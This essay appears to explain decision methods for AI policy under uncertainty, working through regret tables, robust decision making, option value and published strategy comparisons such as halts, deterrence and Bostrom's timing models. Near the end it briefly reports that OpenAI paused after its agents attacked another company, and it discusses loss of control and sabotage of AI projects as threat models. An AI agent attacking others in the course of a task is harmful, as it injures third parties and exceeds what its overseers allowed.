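In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development, held a two-day workshop to find policies that would reduce existential risk from AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how suddenly AI advances and whether laboratories and countries cooperate. Experts chose the developments most likely to lead to each scenario and matched them with actions that the American government or the leading laboratories could take. Small teams of experts and professional forecasters then estimated the effects of these actions.

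In the forecasts about controls over AI hardware, for example, the median chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% in one case and 68% in the other. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, so one person could have produced most of that gap. If five forecasters say 30%, 45%, 51%, 68% and 75%, and the middle one changes her answer to 70%, the median rises from 51% to 68%. Metaculus itself warned readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative.

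The number of organisations is also only indirectly linked to the risk of catastrophe. Having fewer might make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, but it would also concentrate power. A government is more likely to control hardware if it already fears AI or a rival country, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in the slowdown example.

Forecasts of this kind are now much easier to buy. According to Alexander, the startups FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts. A government that orders one about a slowdown could reduce the bias by changing the question. It could ask forecasters to suppose that a court unexpectedly brings an existing slowdown law into force for procedural reasons unrelated to AI's dangers, instead of asking what happens "if Congress passes a slowdown law". Forecasters would then have no reason to infer from the law that AI had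 become more dangerous. The government should also ask them how they expect rivals to respond.

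## Choosing an action when the probabilities are disputed

Suppose a government has estimated how each action would change the risks, but its advisers still disagree about how fast AI will progress. The table compares the government's options using invented losses, which count both the harm AI does and the benefits people miss out on. Under fast progress, AI does most AI research within two years. Under steady progress, this takes about ten years, and under a plateau, AI stays near its present level.

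The number in brackets is the regret, which is the action's loss minus the loss from the best action in the same scenario. The expected losses assume a 20% chance of fast progress, 50% of steady progress and 30% of a plateau.

| Action | Fast progress | Steady progress | Plateau | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 80 (50) | 30 (10) | 0 (0) | 31 | 50 |
| Prepare to slow at a trigger | 50 (20) | 20 (0) | 5 (5) | 21.5 | 20 |
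| Slow at once | 30 (0) | 25 (5) | 30 (30) | 27.5 | 30 |

Slowing at once still leads to a loss of 30 when progress is fast, because some rivals do not slow down. The loss is also 30 in a plateau, because people give up benefits and gain no safety. Preparing leads to a loss of 5 in a plateau, because the inspectors and equipment turn out to be unnecessary.

### Expected loss and regret

To find an action's expected loss, the analyst multiplies each loss by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. For preparing, that is

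0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 21.5

which is the lowest of the three. The rule uses everything the advisers believe, but they have to agree on the probabilities first.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. The government finds the largest regret each action could cause and picks the action with the smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage devised the rule and, according to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), offered it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about their probabilities. The rule also favours preparing, which has a largest regret of 20. A government that looked only at the worst loss would slow at once, because the worst loss from slowing is 30, compared with 50 or 80 for the other actions.

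A drawback of minimax regret is that it doesn't use probabilities, even when people have good ones. It would select the same action even if everybody agreed that the chance of fast progress was one in a million.

Minimax regret can also select a different action when somebody adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose an adviser adds a permanent ban on frontier development, with losses of 5, 60 and 70 in the three scenarios. The ban has by far the highest expected loss, and its largest regret is 70, so the government rejects it. But 5 is now the lowest loss under fast progress, which raises the regret from preparing to 45. The largest regret from slowing at once is still 30, so the rule now selects slowing, and an official who wanted that result could get it by adding a ban to the list.

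### When a forecast can change the choice

The advisers may not need to agree on the probabilities. Suppose they accept that steady progress is more likely than a plateau by 5 to 3, and argue only about p, the probability of fast progress. If progress isn't fast, the average loss is 14.4 from preparing and 26.9 from slowing at once. Slowing at once therefore has the lower expected loss when

20p > 12.5(1 − p)

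which means when p is above about 38%. An adviser who says 10% and one who says 30% should both choose preparation, so they can stop arguing. If the second adviser said 60%, the argument would matter.

Choosing the wrong action adds little to the expected loss when the true probability is close to the threshold. If the true probability is 45%, for example, preparing instead of slowing down raises the government's expected loss by only about two points.

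This analysis assumes that the triggers work in time. If they fire too late, and preparing leads to a loss of 75 instead of 50 under fast progress, the threshold falls to about 22%. The advisers who said 10% and 30% would then disagree about what to do. At the original 20%, preparing still has a slightly lower expected loss than slowing at once (26.5 against 27.5), but its largest regret is now 45, so slowing at once is the better choice under minimax regret.

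A forecast matters to this choice only if it could cross the threshold, and research that moved the advisers' estimates from 5% to 15% would not do so in either case. Finding out whether the triggers would be late might be more useful. A government can partly test this by holding a drill and timing its response, which is much easier than forecasting when AI will automate research.

Continuing as now is hard to justify from this table. Its only advantage over preparing is 5 points in a plateau, so it has the lowest expected loss only for someone who thinks a plateau is at least two thirds likely.

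### Robust decision making

An analyst can work out the thresholds by hand for three scenarios, but she needs a computer when there are dozens of uncertain inputs. RAND's researchers developed robust decision making for such cases. Lempert and Popper say that it grew out of separate work in the early 1990s. They were studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how an imperfect computer model could still inform a policy.

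In the method Lempert and colleagues describe, the analyst first lists the actions open to the decision-maker, the uncertain facts outside her control, the measures of success, and the ways in which these may be related. A computer then simulates the actions in hundreds to millions of combinations. The analyst takes a promising plan and searches for plausible futures in which it fails, rather than looking for the best action in the most likely future. The analyst then works out what the futures in which the plan fails have in common, amends the plan and searches again.

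As a small example, suppose the trigger in the plan to prepare gives a warning two doublings before a capability becomes dangerous. The doubling time could be 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 months, and the government's response could take 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 months. In 10 of these 25 combinations, the response takes longer than two doublings and the plan fails.

The analyst can now test changes to the plan. If the warning comes three doublings ahead, the plan fails in five combinations. If the government instead halves its response time by doing more work in advance, the plan fails in two. With both changes, it fails in none of the combinations.

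The analyst now knows which conditions defeat the plan, but not how often they will occur. The plan fails in 10 of the 25 combinations, but this does not mean it has a 40% chance of failure, because nobody has said that the combinations are equally likely.

The disagreement about probabilities matters again if the amendments have drawbacks. Suppose the extra work and additional false alarms add 3 points of loss in every scenario. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret should still accept the amendments if the old triggers might be late, because they cut that regret from 45 to 23. A government that minimises expected loss, and thinks fast progress is 20% likely, should accept them only if the old triggers would be late in more than 60% of fast futures.

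Lempert and colleagues tested the method on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. RAND experts stood in for people with opposing views, and the team judged every plan by four sets of values. No fixed plan did well in every case. The plan the team kept set environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusted policy each year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. The team then asked the experts to invent surprises and tested the plan against them. The plan still did badly in some futures, which the team described as a bet that the decision-makers would be making. They did not offer the result as advice because the analysis was not detailed enough.

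They also reintroduce probabilities late in the analysis, once only a few uncertainties still matter. The analyst then asks how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion, which is the same test as the 38% threshold.

The greatest danger in this method is leaving out futures that matter. Lempert and colleagues therefore advise including some that may be impossible, since an analyst can remove them later. The method also has no exact definition of "robust". Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, but somebody has to decide what is reasonable. In the table, preparing in time passes in all three scenarios if failure means a regret above 25 points, but it fails whenever progress is fast if the threshold is 15.

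### Applications to AI

Several people have proposed using robust decision making on AI policy, but hardly anyone has done it. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes the general case for such methods, as does the more recent *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, whose author had not seen anyone in AI governance use computers to explore futures in this way. The later paper proposes an open model that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans against tens of thousands of scenarios. It acknowledges that think tanks that all start from one model may all miss the same danger, whereas those that plan separately make different mistakes.

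The nearest application I can be confident of concerns self-driving cars.

 

In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare 500 scenarios. In some, automated vehicles went on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while in others regulators waited until the vehicles were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never saved lives in the long term, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

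That result doesn't carry over to frontier AI. Car crashes kill a few people at a time, and developers can correct a fault after the first accidents. A government can't count on that with an AI system that might escape human control. But the study shows what the method can achieve when people agree on the measure of success, in this case road deaths. Disputes about future car technology mattered less than expected, because early release did at least as well on every set of assumptions that Kalra and Groves tried.

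A similar model of an AI slowdown would need to include how rivals respond, which nobody knows. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes finding out by having laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies tell a public registry what they would do in specified scenarios and what would prompt them to do it. The registry would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

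Mengesha argues that organisations that disagree about the probability of a disaster can still reveal how they would respond to one. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who all wanted to prevent a disaster stopped contributing enough when they didn't know where the danger point lay. Each expected the others to hold back. A registry of planned responses might reduce that fear, though a laboratory could file a cautious plan to please regulators, and a foreign rival might file nothing.

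*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies the same thinking to emergency planning. Governments would list the capabilities they would need in a broad set of AI scenarios, then prioritize those that help in many scenarios or protect cheaply against the worst. This method suits decisions about inspectors and emergency teams. It gives less guidance on whether to slow AI development immediately, because slowing is neither cheap nor useful in every scenario.

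### Keeping options open

So far we have assumed that the government makes one final choice, but it may learn more and change course. Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping choices open until she knows more.

If the government could learn which scenario it was in before choosing, it would slow down under fast progress, prepare under steady progress and continue in a plateau. Its expected loss would be

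0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 16

which is 5.5 points better than preparing without knowing. Waiting for the answer is therefore worth at most 5.5 points, and only if slowing down works as well later as it does now. Suppose fast progress becomes obvious so late that the loss from slowing has risen to 50. Then the answer is worth only 1.5 points, all of which comes from saving the cost of preparation in a plateau.

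The government can also make a slowdown easier to reverse. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends policies designed to be adjusted, such as a safety valve that stops cuts in carbon emissions from becoming too expensive. An AI slowdown could end automatically after a year unless the legislature renewed it. If that reduced the loss from slowing in a plateau from 30 to 12, slowing at once would have the lowest maximum regret, at 12. Its expected loss would be 22.1, almost the same as for preparing, and it would be the better of the two if fast progress were more than about 22% likely.

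A slowdown might not end on time, because legislatures often renew temporary laws, and a rival that takes the lead during a pause may keep it. Continuing development can also have irreversible effects, since nobody can recall published model weights or undo an extinction. A preference for keeping options open therefore doesn't automatically favour slowing down or continuing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, for example, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to avoid disaster and keep the most long-term options, but propose neither winning the race nor slowing it.

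### Planning for forecasts to fail

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that planners should assume their long-term forecasts will probably be wrong. He gives the example of armoured vehicles that the United States designed to fight the Soviet Union and then used in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the tanks burned too much fuel and roadside bombs could destroy the personnel carriers.

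Danzig wants planners to keep forecasting but depend on it less, partly by making some decisions faster. For example, roadside bombs caused between 50% and 80% of American deaths in Iraq from summer 2005 to spring 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. Better forecasting would hardly have helped, because the bombs were already in use. According to one study he cites, the delay was due to resistance within the armed services, whose leaders hoped such wars would be brief.

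He also advises delaying decisions that can wait, buying equipment that people can adapt or replace soon, and developing several competing designs. For AI, a government could pass a law now that lets a regulator stop a training run within days, but wait to choose the tests until it knows what the models can do. It could also give its rules an expiry date, since a rule written for today's models may not suit those of 2029.

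Competition is harder to apply to AI. An army benefits from rival designs because it can choose whichever works best, but rival AI laboratories may rush to beat each other, and an accident at one of them could harm everybody. A government could get the same benefit more safely by funding several different approaches to AI safety.

Danzig's advice also works only if the first surprise is survivable. The Pentagon could still buy better vehicles after people had died. If a single failure could be final, a government has to act before it has seen one, so it has to rely on a forecast. Danzig accepts that large sets of scenarios like RAND's are a good way to test a strategy, but points out that somebody still has to think of the strategy.

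### Whose losses are in the table

The losses in the table reflect value judgements as well as predictions. Suppose an adviser cares as much about future generations as about people alive today, and so multiplies every loss under fast progress by ten because extinction is most likely there. Slowing at once then has a lower expected loss than preparing if fast progress is more than about 6% likely. With the losses in the table, the threshold is 38%.

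Some losses are also easier to see than others. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for planning around early AGI, that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. They answer that people notice a disaster but can't count the inventions that researchers never attempted, and that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. If slowing at once would cause 10 points more of these uncounted losses than the government estimated, under both steady progress and a plateau, the threshold rises from 38% to 53%.

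Better forecasts cannot settle these disputes, but the government can fill in the table once for each set of values and see whether the choice changes, as Lempert and colleagues did with four sets. If the choice changes, elected politicians should decide, and they should be able to see which values led to which action.

The list of scenarios may also leave out what actually happens. The government can't estimate losses for a future nobody has imagined, but it can calculate how much better slowing at once would have to be in that future to change the decision. If it sets aside 10% for "something else" and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion, preparing is still ahead by 5.4 points in the listed scenarios. Slowing would have to be more than 54 points better in the missing scenario to reverse that, and its biggest advantage anywhere in the table is 20 points. With 40% set aside, an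 advantage of just over 9 points would be enough.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

A deeper worry is that an action's long-run effects may be unpredictable and much larger than anything in the table. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). In the simple version, an act such as helping someone across a road might change who meets whom, and so eventually who is born. There is no more reason to expect these effects to be good than bad, so it is reasonable to ignore them. In the complex version, there are serious arguments for expecting good effects and for expecting bad ones, and no agreed way to weigh them.

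Slowing AI is an example of the complex version. It might give safety researchers the time they need, but it might also let a dictatorship catch up, or delay medicines and defences against other catastrophes. These possible effects don't cancel out just because some are good and others are bad.

One response Greaves considers is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If an adviser can say only that fast progress is between 10% and 60% likely, her range includes the 38% threshold, and she can no longer use expected loss to determine which action is better. The range may be an honest description of her position, but the government still has to choose an action.

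The choice is harder still because a planner may not have found all of what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, which are arguments that can reverse the conclusion drawn from earlier ones. For example, one argument for a pause is that it leaves time for safety work. An argument against it is that chips will pile up during the pause, so progress will jump when it ends. A further argument for it is that it gives countries time to build a verification system that would control the jump.

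Suppose n such arguments remain undiscovered, and each independently has a probability f of reversing the choice between two actions. The present choice is right if the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of

(1 + (1 − 2f)^n) / 2

If five undiscovered arguments each have an independent 20% chance of reversing a decision, the chance of ending up with the original decision is 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. These numbers are invented, and most new arguments adjust a decision without reversing it. But the calculation gives some reason to spend more on looking for such arguments before taking an irreversible step.

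Cluelessness isn't a reason to continue as now, since the long-run effects of continuing are just as hard to foresee. Some people conclude that the safest course is to keep humanity alive and leave other decisions to later generations, who will know more. This is the option value argument again, on a much longer timescale. It assumes that later generations will be free to choose and will choose well. A government can't take that for granted if slowing down or racing ahead leaves a few people in control of the most powerful AI.

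## What published comparisons of AI strategies conclude

Several researchers have compared ways of handling advanced AI, and their recommendations range from halting its development worldwide to reaching AGI quickly. Some of these disagreements come from different forecasts, and others from different views about whose interests count.

### A halt or a standoff

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses for governments. Both work at MIRI, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. In the first course, countries build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use it to halt frontier work, possibly for decades. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. The third leaves AI companies mostly alone, and in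 the fourth, countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate each course on four risks:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

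The halt does at least as well as every other course on every risk, so it ranks first however a reader weighs the risks, even if they think AI is easy to control and ignore the first column. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they apply to a halt that countries have agreed to and can enforce. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one separately, along with the benefits that a halt would postpone. A government that tries for a halt and fails will end up on one of the other courses.

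An appendix to the paper lists the assumptions that, if wrong, would change its plans, including that a long international halt is politically and technically feasible and that making AI safe is hard. The paper recommends preparing now and halting "if and when" there is the political will. Political will is a poor trigger because nobody can say in advance what would count as enough.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and that, without verification, each side would assume the other was cheating. They also argue against leaving companies alone, because that would arm terrorists, and against a US project to dominate the world, because China would attack the project before it succeeded.

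Hendrycks and colleagues favour deterrence, combined with keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and strengthening the country's economy and armed forces. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by bribing insiders or secretly corrupting the training run, then attack the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. A state that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI powers.

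Deterrence works only if rivals can find a project and stop it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 50% chance of doing so each year. A three-year project would then have a 12.5% chance of surviving to the end, while a one-year project would have a 50% chance. Faster AI research would therefore weaken deterrence.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts deterrence as one promising strategy but doubts that it could do more than slow AI down. It also warns of military escalation. If laboratories became very hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher point out that security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want much better protection for models, so one part of their strategy could undermine another.

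The proposals for a halt and a standoff rest on similar views of the danger. Like supporters of a halt, Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose control if they let AI systems carry out AI research at full speed. The two sides disagree mainly about whether states could verify a halt. Governments could learn a good deal about that by building an inspection system and trying to cheat it.

### Policies for an uncertain timeline

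The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much more slowly. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and advises governments to promote the spread of AI.

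Resilience is attractive under uncertainty because it helps against many dangers. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better protected whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI. But resilience helps only if enough people survive to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and don't give probabilities. A government could agree with them about the median and still want to prepare for a 5% chance of much faster change.

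*AI is not normal technology* responds to the view that AI is a normal technology. It accepts that the policies based on that view may be right but rejects the reasoning. It argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles past technologies, and that the West should keep developing defences quickly because AI is abnormal and the West's adversaries will not wait. People with opposite forecasts can therefore support some of the same policies, though they may disagree about whether to slow AI development.

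Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on AGI timelines. They argue that governments should want technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend more on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't. For these timeline-dependent policies, they advise governments to state their assumed timeline and when they will revisit it.

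By this test, preparing to slow down mostly suits any timeline, but slowing down immediately does not. Sarma and colleagues include keeping America's competitive advantage among the government's aims. Barnett and Scher would still object to that aim because they think nobody wins a race to superintelligence.

### How much extinction risk the benefits could justify

None of these works calculates how much risk would be worth taking. The economist Charles Jones does, in a simple model of a society deciding how long to run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone (Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*). Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should carry on as long as

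δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

In Jones's example, AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss of life from another year of using AI is worth 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so continuing is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop using AI immediately. The break-even risk is about 1.7%. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and the experts and superforecasters in earlier studies disagreed about the risk by far more than a factor of two.

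If the risk is 1%, society should stop once v has risen from 6 to 10, because richer people have more to lose. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and

v = 6 + ln(c)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. For v to reach 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. Over those 40 years, the risk of extinction adds up to 33%. If γ is 2, extra wealth loses its value faster and

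v = 7c − 1

so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction, at the moment when society adopts AI. It also allows AI to improve medicine. With γ at 2 and his other settings, the value of the future is

7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the share of people who die each year. The 0.01 is a discount rate, adjusted for births. Without AI, m is 1% and growth is 2%, which gives 325. With AI and 10% growth, it gives 341.7. The highest risk worth taking is therefore

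1 − 325 / 341.7 ≈ 4.9%

Even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%, because money can buy only so much wellbeing. But if AI also halves the death rate, the value of the future rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. The gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in lives, so better medicine can offset the risk in a way that more consumption can't.

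Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI improves health. With infinite wealth, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, and he accepts that they would set lower limits on risk. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to cover decisions about pausing, but Houlden posted a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden cases in which a pause was the best choice.

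### The case for launching soon

Bostrom's paper on timing puts waiting at the centre (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who is considering dangerous surgery. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

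(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below 97%. That figure depends heavily on the medicine. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33%.

When waiting makes AI safer, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the death rate before launch, m1 is the death rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives 18.6%, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk started at 50%, the delay would be a little over nine years.

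These results count only people who are alive now. Suppose instead that a government cares only about whether humanity survives, and that the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year (an invented figure). Ordinary deaths then don't affect the calculation, and the government should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. The forecast of AI risk is the same as before, starting at 20%, but the change in whose lives count lengthens the delay from eight months to 29 years.

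In a note at the start of the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted for discussion, Bostrom says that he set aside the analysis of existential risk for humanity as a whole. He does not claim that his calculation settles the matter, and he does not derive a policy from the models alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized the message without these caveats as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

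Bostrom summarizes his recommendation as moving quickly to AGI and then, perhaps, pausing before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can study the finished system, so months spent on it then would reduce the risk more than months spent earlier. This is a plan to slow down at a trigger, the arrival of AGI. It offers no protection against harm that the system causes during development, and it requires somebody with time to spare. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause would come from a leading developer using up its lead, but notes that the lead is a few months at most.

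Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent. But good anti-ageing treatments that did not depend on superintelligence could justify waiting as long as 50 years, because most people would live to see the launch. He gives no probability for such treatments, although they would change his conclusion more than most of the inputs he varies.

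In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery is incomplete because a patient accepts the risk only for herself, while whoever launches a superintelligence accepts it for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse.

### The comparisons side by side

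| Comparison | Options | Assumed future | Value pursued | Method | Conclusion | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | Halt, US project, light regulation, sabotage | Superintelligence within decades, and hard to control | Avoiding extinction and other catastrophes | Judgement of four risks | Build an off switch, then halt | Countries cannot agree on a halt or enforce it |
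| Hendrycks and colleagues | No restrictions, moratorium, monopoly, deterrence | Rivals can find and sabotage AI projects | Security of states | Comparison with nuclear strategy | Deter, restrict access and compete | Projects become too fast or too well hidden to stop |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience or drastic intervention | Effects spread over decades | Limiting harm while spreading benefits | Comparison with past technologies | Build resilience and reduce uncertainty | AI does irreversible harm before institutions adapt |
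| Jones | Use AI or stop | Very fast growth with some risk of extinction | Total wellbeing, with a discount for later years | Economic model | Accept little risk for wealth, much more for longer lives | A different γ, or different effects on health |
| Bostrom | Launch now, later or never | Superintelligence can reverse ageing | Lives of people alive today | Models of life expectancy | Reach AGI quickly, then perhaps pause briefly | Counting future generations, or longer lives without superintelligence |
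| Sarma and colleagues | Policies that do or don't depend on timelines | Date of AGI unknown | American advantage and safety | Sorting policies by timeline | Start with what helps on every timeline | One of those policies does harm on some timelines |

The difference in values is clearest in the level of risk each work allows. Hendrycks and colleagues want a limit close to the three-in-a-million chance that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept for the first atomic bomb test, which scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom's simplest model allows a risk more than 300,000 times as high.

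The methods also leave a gap in how they treat rivals. Jones and Bostrom calculate carefully but mostly assume a single decision-maker, so rivals barely affect their results. Barnett and Scher, and Hendrycks and colleagues, write mainly about rivals but don't estimate how likely different responses are. A government can't simply combine the two approaches. For instance, if a halt has only a 30% chance of holding, most of the benefit of the 29-year delay in the example above disappears.

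### The dispute over pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he proposed that companies coordinate on the speed of development and that countries cooperate, in addition to the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Coordination and cooperation both depend on rivals, so judging whether they would work requires forecasting what rivals will do.

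Amodei also wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up gives this some support. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that companies should slow down, because someone who cares mainly about the lives that faster medicine would save could accept his forecast and want companies to go faster.

ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down, and that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. His position assumes that each company will stop when it should. The laboratories' pauses in summer 2026 are mixed evidence for that assumption, since OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company.

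The Associated Press reported that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. A government is entitled to value the United States staying ahead, but the claim that slowing down would lose the lead is a forecast that depends on whether China would slow down too. If both countries stopped at the same time and could check that the other had stopped, the United States could keep its lead.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

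Publishing a forecast can change whether it comes true, an effect known as reflexivity. Moore's law is the best-documented case. Gordon Moore's observation about chips became a target for the whole industry and a way for thousands of suppliers to agree on a schedule. By 1994, the American chip makers' association was using it as the baseline for its official plans. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

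A forecast of AGI by 2030 could help bring AGI about by persuading investors to pay for the data centres that make it possible. The forecast could also start a race. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, a forecast of a rival's future strength led people to consider an attack, though neither attack took place.

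Warnings can reduce the risk they predict. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% if nobody reacts, and governments reduce it by one percentage point for every point in the published forecast. If forecasters publish 20%, the risk falls to zero and they appear to have been wrong. If they publish nothing, it stays at 20%. Only a forecast of 10% matches the resulting risk, although 20% was the correct estimate of the risk without a response.

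The evidence that forecasts change what they predict is much weaker for AI than for Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues argue that early dates attract money and talent and that late ones encourage complacency, but they don't document a case. Some worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study lowered their estimates because AI risk was getting more attention, which shows only that they expected warnings to work. Comparing investment before and after a famous forecast wouldn't show whether the forecast had an effect, because a surprisingly good new model can lead to both the forecast and the investment.

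Forecasters can at least make the problem visible by publishing both the risk if nobody responds and the risk after the response they expect, which are 20% and 10% in the example. If governments read only the second number and relax, the risk rises back towards 20%.
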